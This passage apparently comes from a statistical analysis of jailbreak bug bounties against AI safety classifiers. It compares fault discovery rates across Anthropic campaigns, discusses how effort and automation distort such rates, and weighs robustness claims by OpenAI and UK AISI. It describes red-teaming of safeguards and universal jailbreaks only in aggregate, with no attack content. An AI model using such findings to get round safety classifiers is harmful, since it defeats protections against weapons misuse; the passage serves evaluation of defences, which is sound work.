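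The demo also shows that an upper limit calculated from zero successes can be too low. All four winners succeeded in the last two of its seven days. If people spent the same number of hours each day, the first five days account for about 2,640 hours without a success, which gives an upper limit of one success per 880 hours. The rate over the next two days was about one per 260 hours.

This can happen because people learn, whereas the calculation assumes a constant rate. Participants also had to pass the levels in order, so success was bound to come late even though the classifiers never changed. Some reliability models allow the rate of discovery to rise before it falls, but fitting one requires far more than four successes.

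### From 13 finds to one

Anthropic's later campaigns show an apparent improvement. The rate of high-risk faults fell by 73%, from 13 in 695,000 queries for the last-generation system to 1 in 198,000 for the production-grade system. If finds are independent and each system has a constant rate per query, the exact 95% intervals are as follows.

| System | High-risk faults | Faults per thousand queries | 95% interval |
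|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't prove the rates are equal, so we need to test the first system directly against the last, the production-grade one. Together they have 14 finds in 893,000 queries, and 22% of those queries went to the production-grade system. If the two were equally hard to break, each find would have a 22% chance of being against the production-grade system. We would then expect it to have about three of the 14 finds, and it would have one or none about 15% of the time.

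This result is mildly encouraging, but it would have been much stronger evidence if the last campaign had been as large as the first. At the same rate, 695,000 queries would have produced three or four finds. If the systems had been equally robust, the chance of a result that favourable would have been about 1% for three finds and 2.5% for four.

Comparing the last-generation system with all three later ones combined gives stronger evidence. The later systems had eight finds in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. So the redesigns as a group may well have made the safeguard harder to break. But this is one of several groupings that someone could choose after seeing the data, and it mixes campaigns with different rewards and questions.

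Every figure so far is based on treating the finds as independent, but several may have come from the same person. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many people were behind the 13 finds. If there were only five, counting each successful person once would make the comparison five to one. Even if the two systems were equally robust, a split at least that favourable to the newer one would occur about 60% of the time, so there would be almost no evidence of improvement.

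None of these comparisons shows whether faults ran out within a single system. To test that, Anthropic would need to publish when each find occurred. Rescorla used the Laplace test, as did Ozment and Schechter, to check whether finds come unusually early on average. The 13 finds against the last-generation system would meet the usual standard of significance only if, on average, they came before hunters had used about 34% of the campaign's total effort. There were only two finds against the exchange classifier, so hardly any pattern in their timing could be convincing.

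### What counts as effort?

The accuracy of a discovery rate depends on its measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues measured effort in queries because their campaigns differed so much in size. For the production-grade system, they also estimated hours from usage logs in five-minute blocks, as in the 2024 bounty. This method can overcount automated work and undercount thinking, since a script left running overnight for eight hours adds eight hours, while an afternoon of thought followed by a single query adds five minutes.

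Sharma and colleagues checked how much automation affected their 2024 estimate by removing queries that arrived more than 1.5 times as fast as the highest manual rate. The estimated total changed by less than 150 hours. This supports the prototype's total of 4,720 hours, but automation may have mattered more in later campaigns, where participants had free access to the model and could send unlimited queries.

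The production-grade system received about 114 queries an hour, and the public demo about 81 chats an hour. Averages like these can come from very different ways of working. If people ran scripts at 1,000 queries an hour for a tenth of the time and typed 15 an hour for the rest, they would average about 114, and scripts would account for 88% of the queries.

Counting only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused also makes the measured effort depend partly on the safeguard itself. If a hunter sends the same 10,000 queries to two systems, and one refuses 6% of them while the other refuses 4%, only the first system's total includes that effort. A stricter system can therefore appear to have been searched more, which lowers its discovery rate. The filter could also exclude a skilled hunter who rarely triggers the classifiers. The effect may be small, because most people who seriously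 attack a safeguard probably have far more than 5% of their queries refused, but outsiders can't check this.

When people search for faults manually, hours are probably a better guide than queries to how many different ideas they tried. For automated searches, the amount of computing would be a better guide to effort, but neither hours nor computing accounts for skill.

### Automated and manual search

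In Mulla and colleagues' 30 security challenges, people who used automation eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for people who worked only by hand. Those who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9%, and those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%.

The comparison doesn't show that automation caused all of the difference. People who can write a script may also be better at the challenges, and those who bother to write one are probably more persistent. But people tended to automate the harder challenges, since there is little reason to write a script for a problem that takes five minutes. That would make automation look less effective than it is.

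Automated sessions used many more attempts than manual ones. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for all 868 sessions they classified as automated, because it would imply about 410,000 attempts in a dataset of 214,271. Subtracting the manual attempts from the dataset total leaves about 72 per automated session, still nine times the manual average.

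A developer whose hunters switch from typing prompts to running scripts could report a much lower discovery rate per query even though the hunters have become more likely to break the safeguard. If automation makes people 1.46 times as likely to succeed but takes nine times as many attempts, the success rate per attempt falls to about a sixth of what it was. In one of the challenges, an automated search obtained the protected information after 613 failed attempts, yet the defence would be rated as strong if measured by finds per thousand queries.

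Automated attackers have since become more capable, as OpenAI's GPT-Red and UK AISI's jailbreak generator show. A hunter who gains access to such a tool could find faults that have been present for years. Yield would then rise while the number of faults stayed the same.

### Other changes that look like progress or decline

A programme's yield and its discovery rate per query can move in opposite directions while the faults in the safeguard stay the same.

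| What changes | Faults recorded per month | Faults per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hunters move to another programme | Fall | Fall |
| Casual participants leave and skilled hunters stay | Fall slightly | Rise |
| Hunters use scripts to send many variations | Rise slightly | Fall |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Rise, then fall | Rise, then fall |
| Hunters get an AI system that suggests better attacks | Rise | Probably rise |

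The first case is common in software bounties, where hunters often take the easy finds and move on. A new kind of attack is harder to allow for. Rescorla describes how people may discover a new class of flaw, find a rash of examples in one program, and then run out of easy ones. During the rash, the program looks as if it is getting worse, and afterwards it looks as if it is improving. Both impressions are wrong if the flaws were there all along and people simply hadn't known to look for them. (If the developer repairs them, the improvement is real, but only for that class.)

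A new model can also change the yield even if the classifiers stay the same. A more capable model may follow a complicated disguised request that an older one would misunderstand, so an attack that used to produce nonsense now produces a detailed answer. This effect was probably small between Anthropic's first two campaigns, whose models came out a few months apart, but it matters more for comparisons over several years.

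### What developers conclude from these numbers

In February 2025, Anthropic explained that its policy allows it to release a more capable model if safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The company hoped its classifiers would do this for models that could substantially help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After people broke the demo, Anthropic concluded that classifiers "can help mitigate these risks, especially if combined with other methods". The results support this modest conclusion, since it took hundreds of people several days to break the system. The conclusion doesn't depend on any claim about how many faults remain.

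Cunningham and colleagues describe their latest system as "production-grade" and say that it showed the strongest robustness of the four. Their reasons are that, in the bounty, it had the lowest discovery rate, the longest minimum discovery time, and no universal jailbreak.

The first reason has the 15% problem described above. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a system with one find will usually have a longer minimum discovery time than a system with 13. If all four systems were equally hard to break and all 21 discovery times came from the same distribution, the system with a single find would still have the longest minimum in about 62% of cases.

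The absence of a universal jailbreak isn't much stronger evidence. Hunters found four in 695,000 queries against the last-generation system. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 in the 198,000 queries against the production-grade system, with a 32% chance of finding none. The three reasons also can't be counted as separate evidence, since they all come from the same small campaign with one high-risk find.

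The paper has much better evidence for its other claims, and makes a good case that the new system uses less computation and rarely refuses harmless requests, with no visible loss of robustness. The researchers measured the refusal rate on a month of real traffic, and the saving in computation is far too large to be due to chance. It is uncertain whether the new system is harder to break, because the upper end of its interval, 0.028 faults per thousand queries, is higher than the rate recorded for the oldest system.

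Developers also use automated tests, which avoid the problem of small numbers. Anthropic ran 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts against an updated version of its early classifiers, and the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the prompts came from methods that Anthropic already knew or could generate, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that nobody had thought of. A bounty covers some of those attacks, but much less precisely.

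OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5's launch configuration blocked every verified severe jailbreak is good evidence that the repairs worked on those attacks. To judge how many others remain, we would need to know whether testers found new jailbreaks less often as testing went on, and how much effort they put in. A developer could make the same claim at launch whether its testers had found ten new jailbreaks in the final week or none for a month.

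UK AISI took only six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and this single success is more informative than a long search that found nothing would be. If the institute's testers could expect to find one such jailbreak per 1,000 hours, they would have had only a 0.6% chance of finding one that quickly. One quick find can therefore rule out a high level of robustness against those testers, whereas thousands of hours without a find can only set an upper limit on how often people with similar skills and tools would find a jailbreak.

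Participants in an external bounty for Fable 5 reportedly found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of searching. If they searched for exactly 1,000 hours, the upper limit on the rate of finds would be about one per 330 hours. The public may search for much longer after release. At a rate just below that limit, people of similar ability would make about 300 finds in 100,000 hours, counting repeats. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the bounty alone can't establish that. To show with 95% confidence that such people would find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, a developer would need about 30,000 hours of searching without a find, more than six times the length of the 2024 bounty.
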